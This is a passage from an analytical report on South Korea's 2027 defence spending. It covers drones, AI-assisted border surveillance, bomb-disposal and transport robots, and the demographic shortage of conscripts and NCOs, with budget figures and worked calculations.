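Much of that would go toward buying the drones. Militarnyi put the 2026 purchase at 20.5 billion won for 11,000 drones, or about 1.9 million won each. Reaching 60,000 by 2029 means buying about 16,000 a year, for roughly 30 billion won annually if the price holds. That would leave about 37 billion won in 2027 for instructors, training grounds and repairs, or 74,000 won ($55) for each of the 500,000. This could pay for a basic introduction, but hardly for the long practice a good attack-drone pilot needs.

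The training cost will also recur, because army conscripts serve for 18 months and about two-thirds of them are new each year. They join the reserve when they leave, so the training is not wasted, but flying skills fade without practice.

### Certification and traffic control

South Korea's K-Blue UAS (unmanned aircraft system) scheme would certify civilian drones for military use so that units can adopt them faster, Jeon reported. Its name appears to come from Blue UAS, the American military's list of approved commercial drones.

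South Korea had no agreed tests for certifying military drones until July 2026. NewsTomato's *군사용 드론 표준규격서 3종 제정…비행성능 시험방법 등 포함* (2026) described the first three standards, from the Defense Agency for Technology and Quality. One defines drone terms and classes. Another explains how to measure flight performance, including maximum flight time and speed, hovering, automatic route flight, emergency return and obstacle avoidance. The third covers heat, cold, humidity, water, dust, vibration, shock and wind.

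The flight and environmental tests apply to multicopters of up to 25 kilograms, so they suit training drones and small attack drones but not the MUAV. They concern flying, and most of the functions they check are automated. None of the tests that NewsTomato listed measures how well a drone recognises a target or cooperates with other drones, so a drone could pass them all and still have AI that fails in the field.

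Certification may also help exporters. In May 2026, South Korean and American defence officials signed a memorandum on drone cooperation and market access, laying the groundwork for common technical standards, according to Financial News' *ROK-U.S. Alliance Accelerates Common Drone Standards, Evolving into a 'Drone Alliance'?* (2026).

The integrated control system is meant to manage military drone traffic. The planned 60,000 training drones and 20,000 expendable ones create a clear need for it. Such a system normally collects each drone's identity, position and planned route, and warns operators when two aircraft come too close. It can also help air defence crews avoid shooting down their own drones. Fixed rules can handle most of this, so the project may not use AI. The system still matters for manned-unmanned operations because helicopters, artillery and drones cannot safely share the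 sky unless operators know where they all are.

Park Su-chan (2026), in *드론·대드론에 8000억…한국군 중복투자 우려*, reported concern that the military was investing twice in drones with similar functions. According to Choi, the procurement agency plans to pool drone orders across the government starting in 2027 and buy fewer types in larger numbers. Larger orders should lower the price, but a drone that suits a ministry's inspection work may not suit an infantry squad whose signals are being jammed.

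### Defences against drones

Jeon reported that the ministry would start by placing counter-drone systems in front-line areas near North Korea in the short term, with proven commercial equipment entering service from 2027. Lasers, high-power microwave weapons and cheap interceptor drones are to follow. A laser heats one drone until it fails, whereas a microwave weapon can damage the electronics of several at once, which makes it attractive against swarms. AI may help such systems tell a drone from a bird, but the weapons do not depend on it.

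This programme has lost funding in a political dispute before. The Assembly cut funding for an integrated front-line anti-drone system when it passed a reduced budget during the impeachment crisis of December 2024, according to Bizhankook's *'Frontline Anti-Drone Integrated System' Budget Slashed*. Lee's party led the opposition that pushed the reduced budget through.

### Tests and exercises

The procurement agency requested 43.4 billion won for coastal surveillance drones in 2027, but the cabinet's proposal included only 0.24 billion. For drones that fire rifles, the proposal included 4.3 billion of the 10.3 billion won requested. *Homegrown Unmanned Systems Neglected* reported that both projects were late and that their systems had failed to meet performance requirements.

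Critics in that article said the cuts were excessive and that the government was neglecting South Korean manufacturers while paying almost in full for foreign loitering munitions. Yoo Yong-won, an opposition lawmaker on the defence committee, called the government's response to drone warfare slow. Still, it makes sense to hold back production money for a drone that has not passed its tests. The critics have a better case if the cuts also stop work to fix the faults, but the budget figures do not show whether they do.

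South Korea's military has used drones in exercises, but these have given little evidence of how well the drones work. In May 2025 the navy flew a reconnaissance drone off Ulsan to check whether commercial unmanned systems were practical for its operations. Drones also took part in a joint live-fire exercise at Pocheon, north of Seoul, in May 2026. Reports of the two events don't include hit rates, losses or performance under jamming.

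In 2025 the ministry also made the army's 36th Infantry Division the first demonstration unit for trying out small drones and counter-drone equipment, according to Asia Business Daily's *Training 500,000 Drone Warriors... First Drone Demonstration Unit Designated*. The division had used drones for security at the Winter Youth Olympics in Gangwon, and its area includes both towns and mountains. That experience is useful, but guarding a sports event is far easier than flying drones against an army that jams their radio signals and tries to shoot them down.

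### The end of the Drone Operations Command

President Yoon's government created the Drone Operations Command, a joint headquarters in Pocheon, in 2023. Until 2026 it controlled most strike drones, while the army, navy, air force and marines largely ran their own reconnaissance drones. The defense ministry announced in June 2026 that it would hand the command's units to the four services, so that each could find and attack targets with its own drones. The command would become the Defense Drone Headquarters, which would develop concepts and support purchases but no longer command units in combat.

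Bahk reported that officials said the change followed Ukraine's experience, where specialist units flew the drones at first and ordinary divisions, brigades and battalions gradually took them over. The change also had a political cause. Shim and Kim reported that Lee's government dismantled the command in the fallout from prosecutors' allegations that a military drone flight into North Korea was intended to justify Yoon's declaration of martial law in 2024. In June 2026, a court sentenced Yoon to 30 years in prison over the flight.

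Both explanations can be true. The new structure suits a plan to give every squad a drone, because a central command would struggle to direct tens of thousands of small aircraft. But four services that develop their own drones are more likely to buy overlapping types, so the new headquarters needs enough authority to prevent that.

Oh Dong-ryong (2026), in *드론본부가 '옥상옥' 되는 순간, 드론전은 진다*, doubted that the drone headquarters would be useful. He warned that South Korea would lose a drone war if the headquarters became "a roof on top of a roof", a Korean expression for a needless extra layer of management. By early November the sign at the gate had changed. The ministry said the reorganisation cost little more than the new sign and some office alterations, all paid for from the old command's budget. The low cost is welcome, but it suggests that the headquarters has gained few new resources for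 its new job.

### Chinese components

Small drones need motors, batteries, cameras and flight controllers, which Chinese factories make cheaply. If an army relies on these parts, China could stop deliveries in a crisis, and a component might leak data or contain a hidden fault. Shim and Kim reported that Ahn cited security when he promised in June 2026 that the military's new drones would use only domestic components.

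South Korea will find that promise hard to keep. Son Ji-hye (2026) reports in *정부, K-드론 키운다…3691억→6015억 '마중물'* that domestic small and medium-sized drones lose to Chinese products on price. In Financial News' *K-drone ecosystem needs to be revitalized...technology-focused support is urgently needed* (2026), Hwang In-seong of the Korea Aerospace Research Institute said the underlying difficulty is that the country has no large market for parts such as motors. Manufacturers will not build a motor factory without orders, so drone makers have no South Korean motors to order.

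The government hopes to solve this by being a large and reliable customer. Its June 2026 drone strategy aims to create about 2 trillion won of public demand over five years, or 400 billion won a year, under a new office that reports to the prime minister, according to Jeong Jong-o (2026), in *앞으로 5년 동안 2조원 규모 공공수요 드론 시장 만든다*. The defence ministry will also work with other ministries to standardise batteries and other key parts, so that one factory can supply several drone makers. If all 80,000 planned training and expendable drones were quadcopters, they would need 320,000 motors, a demand that manufacturers could plan for.

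It is also unclear what "domestic" covers. An electric motor assembled in South Korea may still contain Chinese magnets, and a rule about finished components would not remove the dependence on those magnets. The promise also does not cover the loitering munitions that South Korea buys abroad.

A domestic supply would matter most in a long war. In *한국의 드론 안보*, a brief for the Asan Institute, a Seoul think tank, Yang Uk (2026) argued that drone warfare has become a contest over who can keep producing drones as fast as the fighting destroys them. He criticised South Korea for still thinking mainly about acquiring aircraft. The 2027 budget partly supports his criticism, since its published goals are mostly numbers of drones to buy. The support for domestic parts partly addresses the problem, but the ministry has set no comparable public target for how many drones South Korean factories should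 be able to make each month in wartime.

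## Machines that take over soldiers' duties

Three programmes in the 2027 budget would automate work soldiers now do. One upgrades the surveillance system at the general outpost (GOP) along the Demilitarized Zone (DMZ). Another buys robots that find and remove explosives, and the third, called D.AX, tests physical AI in transport, base guarding and the handling of dangerous materials. The border upgrade could free up the most soldiers. But for two years running, every company tested for the contract has failed, and a parliamentary committee cut the project's funding by 90 per cent.

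A machine helps a commander who has too few soldiers only if it replaces soldiers, meaning that the unit can do the same duty with fewer people, counting those who operate and repair the machine. If the same number of people do the duty better or more safely, the machine assists them instead.

### What happened to the money

On 16 November the National Assembly's defence committee cut 44.9 billion of the 50 billion won (about $37 million) requested for the border upgrade, according to Jeon Hyun-geon (2026), in *GOP 과학화경계 내년 예산 90% 잘려…51억만 사실상 ‘올스톱’*. This was about a third of the committee's total cuts to ten procurement projects. Jeon wrote that the main work could hardly begin in 2027 with the remaining 5.1 billion won.

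The full Assembly probably did not restore any of the money the committee cut from the upgrade, though reports of the enacted budget give no final amount for it. If the upgrade belongs to the ministry's line for AI and manned-unmanned systems, the committee's cut would explain most of that line's fall of 51.4 billion won.

The December reports give no final amount for the explosives robots either, but the committee cannot have cancelled them. It cut about 95 billion won in total from nine other projects. Even if that whole cut had come from the robots' budget, about 75 billion of the proposed 169.9 billion won ($127 million) would have remained. The final vote could still have changed the amount.

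D.AX is the only one of the three with a confirmed amount, the 28.5 billion won for physical AI in the enacted budget.

### How the border system works

The military built the present system in three rounds, in 2011, 2013 and 2014. The upgrade would replace nearly all of it, at a total cost of 465.1 billion won ($347 million), and add AI. An alarm would pass through five steps:

1. **Fence sensors.** Optical fibre runs through a mesh on the fence. Cutting or bending the fibre changes the light inside it, which sets off an alarm and shows the control room which stretch has moved.
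2. **Cameras.** The nearest camera turns to that stretch. Other cameras, some of which detect body heat, watch the ground on both sides.
3. **AI classification.** Software examines the picture and labels the cause as a person, an animal or something else.
4. **The operator's check.** A soldier in the control room looks at the live picture, replays the recording if necessary and decides whether to call out a team.
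5. **The response team.** A few soldiers go to the fence, look for damage or footprints and search the area.

According to Jeon, the military reasons that AI can tell people from animals, which would reduce false alarms and let the army make deep cuts in the number of guards. These cuts are the main novelty, and the case for them depends on false alarms falling.

### Why a small error rate still produces many alarms

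The army's requirement allows an average of five false alarms a month for each 500 metres of sensor. The front is roughly 250 kilometres long, or 500 such stretches, so a system that barely met the requirement could produce 2,500 false alarms a month, about 83 a day.

That figure covers only alarms caused by a malfunction. The procurement agency classes alarms set off by animals, wind or rain as "unnecessary alarms" and does not fail a bidder for them, because it considers the sensor to have correctly detected its surroundings. A soldier in the control room still has to check these alarms unless software filters them out.

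Suppose, for illustration, that wind, deer and falling branches disturb each stretch 100 times a day, and that the AI correctly dismisses 99 per cent of these events:

500 stretches × 100 disturbances × 0.01 = 500 needless alarms a day

That is one every three minutes somewhere along the front. Better software that dismissed 99.9 per cent would reduce the number to 50, but a storm that caused ten times as many disturbances would return it to 500.

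The load looks manageable for one control room. A room covering 10 kilometres would receive 20 of the 500 alarms, and checking them at three minutes each would take an hour a day. If the operator could settle all but one in five from the screen, a team would go out four times. On a stormy day, the same room would have 200 alarms and 40 call-outs. If each call-out took an hour, two teams would be busy almost around the clock.

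The hours of work alone therefore do not rule out a much smaller guard force, but distance limits the cuts more tightly. A person on foot takes about 15 minutes to cover a kilometre, so even on a quiet night the army must keep its teams close enough together to reach an alarm in time. If both of a sector's teams are out checking false alarms, the next alarm has to wait.

Because real crossings are so rare, operators also tend to become less attentive and assume that the next alarm is false. If three people a year crossed the whole front, only about one alarm in 60,000 would be real. During a conscript's 18 months of service, the control room in this example would record about 11,000 false alarms and probably no crossings.

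### Crossings that the guards missed

Any fair judgement of the machines has to compare them with human guards, who get tired and cold and also miss people. On 2 October 2012, a North Korean soldier climbed the fences undetected in Goseong, at the eastern end of the front, and knocked on a barracks door to give himself up.

Three later crossings in Goseong exposed faults at different steps of the electronic system. On the evening of 3 November 2020 a North Korean man climbed the fence and no alarm sounded. Soldiers caught him about 14 hours later. Military inspectors found that a screw had come loose inside a sensor part at the top of the fence, so the part did not register his weight.

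On 16 February 2021 another man swam south around the end of the border and crawled through a drain under the coastal fence, which is monitored by similar equipment. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, South Korea's military high command, found that cameras had picked him up ten times and soldiers had missed him eight of those times. Two alarms sounded, and the operator dismissed both as false. The local unit had not known the drain existed.

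On 1 January 2022 the man who had climbed the fence in 2020 climbed it again, this time going north. The sensor raised an alarm and cameras recorded him five times. A six-member response team went to the fence and reported nothing wrong. Operators then replayed the recording, but the server's clock was a few minutes off, so they watched the wrong part. Soldiers spotted him inside the DMZ almost three hours after he crossed the fence, too late to stop him from reaching North Korea.

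AI classification might have changed the second and third cases, because an operator is less likely to dismiss an alarm when the software has marked a human figure on the screen. It would not have tightened the screw, found the drain, or stopped a team at the fence from overlooking signs that someone had just climbed over. A miss rate can't be calculated from these cases, because crossings that guards catch in time attract far less attention.

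The procurement agency has tried smaller additions, including a rail-mounted robot and an AI system that analyses video and sound, both bought through a fast-track purchase described by Dominguez and Cazalet in *South Korea to deploy rail-mounted robot, AI-based surveillance systems*. The main system has not changed in the same way, and Jeon reported that its usefulness is still disputed because of repeated false alarms and breakdowns.

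### Two rounds of failed tests

The procurement agency planned to test the upgrade from June to November 2025 and choose a supplier that December. Three companies passed the first assessment and installed equipment in the area of the army's 9th Infantry Division, but all three fell short of the requirements. The agency invited bids again in March 2026 and tested equipment from two companies, but both systems exceeded the limit on false alarms.

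The five suppliers' entries failed even though alarms caused by animals and weather did not count against them. By the agency's definition, the alarms that did count came from malfunctions. Jeon does not say whether the cause was sensors, wiring or software. The results therefore show that none of the entries over two years met the army's standard for reliable equipment, but they do not prove that AI cannot tell a deer from a person.

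Because everyone has failed the tests, the agency intends to review whether the army's requirements or the test conditions are too strict. The Assembly's defence committee instead told it to rewrite the requirements to match real conditions in the field, then rerun the competition fairly and transparently. Critics had already pointed out that a test from June to November leaves out winter, when snow and ice can affect both fences and cameras; the 2022 crossing took place in January.

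Doubling the permitted number of malfunction alarms would give a control room covering 10 kilometres about seven a day, which an operator could handle. But relaxing the limit would be risky if the test still left out animals, weather and winter. A better measure would be the number of alarms of every kind that a soldier has to check over a full year.

The government had already cut 30 billion won from the project in its July 2025 supplementary budget because testing was late. In all, that budget cut 87.8 billion won from seven weapons projects, including this one, according to The Asia Business Daily. Observers now expect the system to enter service at least a year later than planned.

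### From 22,000 guards to 6,000

Defence Minister Ahn Gyu-back announced on 7 April 2026 that AI surveillance would let the army cut its GOP guards from about 22,000 to about 6,000. The cut of 16,000 is nearly three-quarters of the guard force and about 3.6 per cent of the active military. His target date is 2040, and before each stage there would be a review of whether the arrangement works militarily, according to Song Dae-seong (2026), in *[군대가 바뀐다①]병역자원 33만→12만…드론·로봇·AI로 바뀌는 전장*. Soldiers would wait in mobile units and respond when the AI detected something unusual, instead of guarding the fence continuously.

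Cutting the number of guards to 6,000 would leave the army with 24 for each kilometre of the front, down from about 88 now. If they worked in three equal shifts, eight would be on duty per kilometre at any time, and fewer when some were absent for leave, training or illness.

Ahn mainly argues that the army has no choice as the number of young men falls. Stars and Stripes (2026) quoted him as saying that South Korea could no longer have "hundreds of thousands of troops stand in lines along the wire fence". His own figure for the number of guards is far lower, but his point about the old method still holds.

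Away from the fence, the ministry also wants to hand more of the guarding of rear bases to private companies and coastal surveillance to the Coast Guard, according to The Korea Times' *Defense minister pushes military overhaul to address troop shortage* (2026). These changes would free soldiers without new machines, but the state would still have to pay others to do the work. At a seminar in June, Ahn spoke of moving coastal as well as GOP guarding to AI (Jeon, 2026).

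Some people feared a sudden gap at the border. Ahn replied on Facebook that the cuts would come in phases and that there was "no need to fear that troop numbers will be reduced tomorrow", as translated in TASS's *South Korea to pivot to AI border surveillance amid baby shortage*. His answer is reasonable, but it would be stronger if the ministry had published the test that each phase must pass, such as a maximum number of missed intruders in exercises.

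A commentary in Financial News (2026) discussed the planned cut alongside the possibility that Kim Jong Un would speed up his nuclear programme and use South Korea as a hostage to deter an American attack. Fence guards cannot stop a nuclear missile, so their number matters little to that danger. It matters more for detecting infiltration and giving early warning of a ground attack, because fewer guards would be there to notice either if the sensor network were jammed or damaged.

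North Korea has also begun to mark and fortify its side as a formal border. In response, the South is speeding up its rebuilding of the DMZ guard posts it demolished under a 2018 military agreement. One group of rebuilt posts will test drones, unmanned surveillance and remote weapon stations, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Accelerated Restoration of Demolished GPs*. These stations let a soldier behind cover aim and fire a mounted gun using a camera and a screen. The army is therefore adding posts in front of the line it plans to thin, and they will need their own crews, even if small.

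Computing power is another possible obstacle. The military estimates that it needs about 50,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, but it has only about 1 per cent of that number, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Only 1% of Needed GPUs Secured, No Place to Store Them*. The state weapons research agency gave up on buying 320 more because it had no suitable room for them. Intelligence service rules forbid using commercial cloud companies, and new underground data centres protected against electromagnetic pulses would cost more than 2 trillion won.

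This shortage is a serious problem for military AI as a whole but matters less for the border plan. The estimate of 50,000 covers all of the military's AI needs. Training a large model takes thousands of processors, but a trained program that looks for people in camera images can run on modest hardware in or near the control room. The shortage would matter more at the border if the army wanted to retrain its software often on new footage from the whole front.

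The public debate has largely overlooked how long the equipment will last. The present system was only about six to nine years old when the sensor failed in 2020. If the replacement enters service around 2028, it will be about 12 years old in 2040, when the army plans to depend on it most. The ministry may have to pay for another replacement before it completes the cut.

### Robots for mines and bombs

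Mines are a daily danger for soldiers who work in the DMZ. In his Armed Forces Day speech on 1 October 2026, President Lee said he was still pained by a recent mine explosion there that injured several soldiers (Seong Seok-woo and Choi Jong-geun, 2026, *李대통령 "DMZ 불의의 사고로 장병 부상…지금도 마음 아파*).

A bomb-disposal robot is typically a small tracked vehicle with cameras and a mechanical arm. Its operator drives it by radio or cable from a safe distance, so a premature explosion would destroy the robot rather than kill a person. Sensors such as a metal detector or ground-penetrating radar help find buried objects. The operator then uses the arm to move the object or to place a small charge beside it and destroy it in place.

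The robot does little to reduce the size of the team. Somebody has to drive it, judge what the sensors have found, keep other people away and repair the vehicle. A specialist also has to go forward when the robot gets stuck or its arm cannot reach. Robots could save labour in clearing a large minefield if one operator supervised several that searched by themselves, but the budget reports do not describe the machines in enough detail to tell whether they can do this. The stronger reason to buy them is safety, which would apply even if South Korea had plenty of conscripts.

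### The D.AX trials

"AX" is common Korean shorthand for "AI transformation", and the D presumably stands for defence. Yi Jong-yoon reported that the ministry chose the three fields because machines could greatly reduce the number of soldiers needed there. An even split of the money would give each field 9.5 billion won ($7 million), enough for trials at a few sites.

Transport has the clearest potential to reduce the number of soldiers needed. Five lorries normally need at least five drivers, but if four of the lorries can follow a crewed one by themselves, one driver can move the same load. Bases are a good place to begin, because the routes are short and the army controls the traffic. Driving autonomously on public roads and battlefield tracks is much harder.

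Guarding a base is a smaller version of the GOP problem. Cameras and patrol robots can watch the perimeter while a few soldiers wait to respond. A 5-kilometre base fence is a fiftieth as long as the front, so at the rates in the earlier example it would have about ten needless alarms a day. Mistakes are also less dangerous far from the border. But the ministry also plans to use private guards for this duty, and unlike the machines, they need no trial.

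The December report did not specify which dangerous materials the machines would handle, but they could include fuel, chemicals or ammunition. A robot that lifts shells in a depot might replace some workers, because the task is repetitive and the building is familiar. A robot that enters the site of a chemical leak mostly protects the people who would otherwise go in.

The cabinet approved only 3 per cent of the money requested for 2027 for Hanwha Aerospace's Arion-SMET, a multipurpose unmanned vehicle that the military had already selected, Financial News reported. At a trade show in August, Song described vehicles of this type that carry more than 450 kilograms of supplies and scout ahead. The government is thus paying for new trials of machine transport while delaying the purchase of a vehicle built for the job. It may have good reasons, such as unfinished tests, but the delay postpones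 any reduction in the number of soldiers needed.

### Which machines replace soldiers

The table sorts the programmes by their likely effect on how many people a duty needs. The ministry has not published such a classification, so the last column is a judgement based on each programme's tasks.

| Programme | 2027 money (billion won) | Work left for people | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOP upgrade | 50 proposed, 5.1 after committee | Checking alarms, responding, repairs | Replaces guards if it passes its tests |
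| Explosives robots | 169.9 proposed | Driving the robot, judging finds, securing the area | Assists |
| D.AX transport | Part of 28.5 | Supervising vehicles, loading, repairs | Could replace drivers |
| D.AX base guarding | Part of 28.5 | Checking alarms, responding | Could replace sentries |
| D.AX dangerous materials | Part of 28.5 | Planning, supervision, emergencies | Mostly assists |
| Multipurpose unmanned vehicle | 3% of request | Directing the vehicle, repairs | Mostly assists |

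The GOP upgrade is the only programme here for which the ministry has publicly said how many posts would be saved, and its figure of 16,000 may be gross. Ahn has not said whether the remaining 6,000 would include the technicians who keep the sensors, cameras and network running. If the army needed 2,000 technicians in addition to the 6,000, the net saving would be 14,000.

Drones show how much of this support work unmanned equipment can need. Song (2026), in *[군대가 바뀐다④] 드론 30배 늘리면 병력도 줄까…'소총 대신 조종기' 軍이 바뀐다*, gives the example of the American MQ-9 Reaper, which has nobody on board but needs a pilot and a sensor operator on the ground, along with maintenance crews and a satellite link. The US Marine Corps set up a battalion in June 2026 to maintain large unmanned aircraft. A fence camera is far simpler than a Reaper, but one loose screw contributed to the 2020 crossing, and the army would have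 thousands of parts to inspect along a mountainous front.

Spending favours machines that assist soldiers over machines that replace them. If the robot programme kept its full 169.9 billion won and the border upgrade kept only 5.1 billion, robots would receive more than four-fifths of the money for the three main programmes. These robots make a dangerous job safer but free few soldiers for other duties.

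## How large the shortage of soldiers is

South Korea has about 450,000 people in uniform, some 50,000 fewer than its official target. The supply of conscripts will change little before 2035 and then drop quickly. Under today's rules, the armed forces would have about 170,000 conscripts in 2040, down from roughly 270,000 now. The shortage of non-commissioned officers (NCOs) is already acute, mainly because too few young people want the job.

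### Three measures of the shortage

News reports often confuse the number of men who reach service age each year, the number of people in uniform, and the gap between the number in uniform and the number of posts the military is supposed to fill (its authorised strength).

The defence ministry measures the service-age population by counting men aged 20, the age when most conscripts start. According to Song, there were 332,000 of them in 2019 and 257,000 in 2022, and the ministry expects 228,000 in 2035 and 120,000 in 2043. The Independent put the number at about 230,000 in 2025.

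South Korea had about 690,000 troops in the early 2000s, according to a ministry document released by the ruling-party lawmaker Choo Mi-ae and reported in Reuters' *South Korea's military has shrunk by 20% in six years* (2025). The number fell from 563,000 in 2019 to 450,000 in July 2025, according to Militarnyi's *South Korea's Army Shrunk by More Than 100,000 Troops in Six Years*. NewsTomato's *2040년까지 단계적 병력 감축…국방총인력 50만 목표 2차 국방개혁 착수* (2026) reports that it was still a little over 450,000 in August 2026 and that the ministry planned to cut about 100,000 by 2040.

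The Defense Post's *S.Korea Military Downsized 20% in Six Years Due to Declining Birthrate* put the shortage at around 50,000 people, about 21,000 of them NCOs. The shortage is measured against authorised strength, so if the government lowered that to 350,000, the shortage would disappear on paper even with no new recruits.

| | 2019 | 2025 | 2035 | 2040 | 2043 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men aged 20 | 332,000 | about 230,000 | 228,000 | about 140,000 (estimated from births) | 120,000 |
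| People in uniform | 563,000 | 450,000 | – | about 350,000 (ministry plan) | – |
| Gap to the 500,000 target | – | about 50,000 | – | – | – |

The figure 500,000 has been the target for active troops, but it is also the ministry's planned total for the whole defence workforce in 2040, down from 560,000 now. That total includes civilian employees (Lim Hee-su, 2026, *현역병 '4→3계급' 축소... 국방부, 64년 만의 군 인력 구조 대수술*) and standing reservists, of whom the ministry wants 50,000. A headline about "500,000 troops by 2040" therefore overstates the planned active force by about 150,000. Reports also differ on the size of the current workforce, which NewsTomato's *2040년까지 군 간부 비율 63%·단기 장교 복무기간 단축 추진* (2026) gave as 580,000.

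### How much of the decline was planned

South Korea's armed forces shrank because of government plans as well as falling births. The Ministry of National Defense's *2020 Defence White Paper* set out a plan to cut standing troops from 618,000 in 2017 to 500,000 by 2022. Almost all of the cuts were to come from the army. Under the ministry's *2018 Defense White Paper*, the army was to shrink from 464,000 to 365,000 by 2025, while the navy stayed at 70,000.

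The armed forces lost 113,000 people between 2019 and 2025. The first 63,000 were planned cuts, which brought the total down to 500,000, and the other 50,000 are the shortfall. The two parts are not fully independent, because the government knew that smaller cohorts were coming when it planned the cuts. The often repeated 20 per cent decline covers both parts and is more than twice as large as the unplanned shortfall.

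### From yearly intake to soldiers in service

A simple relation links the number of recruits to the number of conscripts in the barracks:

conscripts in service = yearly intake × length of service in years

With an 18-month term, the barracks hold everyone who joined in the past year and half of those who joined the year before. The armed forces took in about 185,000 active-duty recruits in 2025, down from 256,000 in 2013, according to The Korea Daily's *mental health military exemption* (2026). The calculation for today is therefore:

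185,000 × 1.5 = 277,500 conscripts

The ministry says conscripts make up 60 per cent of the force, or about 270,000 people, so the formula's result is within 3 per cent of the real number. The formula leaves out the slightly longer terms in the navy and air force, which would raise the result, and early discharges, which would lower it.

For the late 2030s, the intake has to be estimated. The 185,000 recruits of 2025 were equal to about 80 per cent of that year's 20-year-old men. The rest failed the medical examination, did another form of service, became officers or NCOs, or postponed enlistment. South Korea recorded about 327,000 births in 2018 and 272,000 in 2020, a little over half of them boys, which means about 168,000 men aged 20 in 2038 and 140,000 in 2040. If 80 per cent of them enlist, the intake will be about 134,000 in 2038 and 112,000 in 2040:

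134,000 × 1.5 = 201,000 conscripts in 2038

112,000 × 1.5 = 168,000 conscripts in 2040

The table shows how these results change with a longer term or a larger share of men enlisting. Each figure applies one year's intake to the whole term, so it slightly understates the number of conscripts while cohorts are shrinking.

| | Men aged 20 | Intake at 80% | 18 months | 21 months | 24 months | 18 months, 90% enlisting |
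|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 230,000 | 185,000 | 278,000 | 324,000 | 370,000 | 311,000 |
| 2038 | 168,000 | 134,000 | 201,000 | 235,000 | 268,000 | 227,000 |
| 2040 | 140,000 | 112,000 | 168,000 | 196,000 | 224,000 | 189,000 |
| 2043 | 120,000 | 96,000 | 144,000 | 168,000 | 192,000 | 162,000 |

Song's article refers to an "era of 120,000 conscripts", another common mistake, which is corrected in the last row. The 120,000 figure is the number of men who will turn 20 in 2043. Not all of them will enlist, but those who do will serve for more than a year, so the number serving at one time would be closer to 144,000.

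The length of service has a large effect on the shortage. The government began shortening the army's term from 21 months to 18 in 2018. At today's intake, adding three months in every service would provide about 46,000 more soldiers, nearly enough to close the current gap. The 10-month term that Lee has proposed as one option would cut the number of conscripts to 154,000 if everyone chose it. A longer term would help less in 2040 because each extra month would apply to fewer men. Keeping as many conscripts as today would then require each to serve about 30 months.

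Enlisting a larger share of each cohort would help even less. Raising the share from 80 to 90 per cent would add 21,000 conscripts in 2040. Even if the military took every 20-year-old man in the country, including those with serious illnesses, it would have 210,000 conscripts, still far fewer than now.

The ministry is nevertheless tightening the rules on exemption. From 1 January 2027 it plans to end a category that lets men with conditions such as depression do non-military service after six months of treatment. Only those with at least a year of treatment would avoid active duty. The Military Human Rights Center, a campaign group, told the ministry that the change would raise the risk of self-harm and suicide, and would favour men who can afford a year of care. Data the group obtained show that more than 200 soldiers a month are already waiting for a bed in a military psychiatric ward.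 The formula counts recruits with such conditions as full soldiers, but the group's strongest point for planners is that these men may take up more of their commanders' time than their own work makes up for.

### Why births settle most of the outcome

The men who will be 20 in 2040 have already been born, so only immigration can add to their number, and only by a few. The ministry's projections closely match the birth records. About 225,000 of the roughly 438,000 babies born in 2015 were boys, and the ministry expects 228,000 men aged 20 in 2035. About 118,000 of the 230,000 babies born in 2023 were boys, and it projects 120,000 men aged 20 in 2043.

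The decline is uneven. Births rose to 497,000 in 2007, so the group turning 20 in 2027 is somewhat larger than the 2025 group. Annual births then stayed above 430,000 until 2015 and fell by almost half over the next eight years. The number of available men will therefore stay near or above its present level for about a decade and then fall sharply. The ministry calls this drop after 2035 a "second population cliff."

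The fertility rate, the average number of children a woman would have over her lifetime, has recently recovered a little. It was 0.93 in April 2026, according to Yi Whan-woo (2026) in *What Lee Jae Myung's selective enlistment plan means for Korea's shrinking military*, up from the 0.75 that News Central's *South Korea Military Shrinks 20% Over Birthrate* reported a year earlier. But boys born in 2026 will not turn 20 until 2046.

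Projections of total troop strength are much less reliable than projections of how many men will turn 20. In 2023 the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses (KIDA), a state-funded research institute, projected that the military would shrink to around 450,000 troops in 2033. The military reached that level in 2025. KIDA must have misjudged something that people can still change, such as how many men enlist at a given age, how many pass the examination, or how many volunteers sign up and stay. Births cannot explain the error, since every man who turned 20 in those years was born long before KIDA made its projection.

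KIDA also expects the total to fall below 400,000 for the first time in 2038 if the system stays the same. That date is consistent with the formula, since adding the estimated 201,000 conscripts to today's 180,000 or so officers and NCOs gives about 381,000. If the number of volunteers continued to fall, the total would fall below 400,000 sooner.

### Too few sergeants and junior officers

The average number of serving staff sergeants, the lowest NCO rank, fell by more than a third, from about 43,000 in 2021 to 27,300 in 2025, according to ministry data in An Ga-eul's *병장이 150만원 받는데, 하사 월급 213만원?* (2026). The combined number of staff sergeants and second and first lieutenants, the two lowest officer ranks, fell from 63,600 to 45,600 over the same period. Staff sergeants made up 87 per cent of that loss.

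The cohort of young men also shrank in this period, but only by a few per cent a year, too slowly to explain the sharp fall in NCO recruitment in 2023. The military filled 91.5 per cent of the NCO places it offered in 2021 and 86.0 per cent in 2022. The rate then fell 31 points to 55.1 per cent in 2023 and dropped to 50.1 per cent in 2024, before rising to 61.0 per cent in 2025.

Officer recruitment has also weakened. The army's university training corps (ROTC) produced only 78 per cent of its target number of officers in 2026, the fourth yearly fall in a row, according to Oh Dong-ryong's *ROTC 임관 충족률 78%, 부사관은 계획의 절반… 초급간부 '양성 절벽'* (2026). The army had lowered that target by about 500 over four years, so the percentage understates the decline.

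Many people inside and outside the military blame the rapid rise in conscripts' pay. The basic pay of a sergeant, the highest conscript rank, rose from 608,500 won a month in 2021 to 1.5 million won (about $1,125) in 2026. A new staff sergeant's basic pay rose only from 1.68 million to 2.13 million won, which reduced it from 2.8 times the top conscript's pay to 1.4 times. Staff sergeants also commit to four years of service, compared with 18 months for conscripts. Allowances widen the pay gap again, but the ministry's estimate that a staff sergeant takes home about 41 million won ($31,000) a year assumes roughly 247 hours of work a month, including overnight and weekend duty.

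The timing fits this explanation reasonably well, but conscripts' pay is unlikely to be the only cause. Lee Il-woo of the Korea Defense Network, a private defence group, told Yi Whan-woo that many young people would rather start a civilian career early than give up their freedom for a junior NCO's pay.

*유영하 "여성 징병제 도입 논의 시작해야"* (Cho Jeong-hun, 2026) reported that the number of medical students who enlisted as ordinary conscripts rose from 150 in 2020 to 2,838 by August 2025. Conscripts serve for 18 months and military doctors for 36, but the rise exaggerates the effect of the longer term because medical students boycotted classes from February 2024 in a dispute with the government, and many used the break to complete their service. In October 2026, Yoo Young-ha, an opposition lawmaker, cited the rise as a reason to check whether the ministry can find enough technical NCOs willing to serve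 for four or five years.

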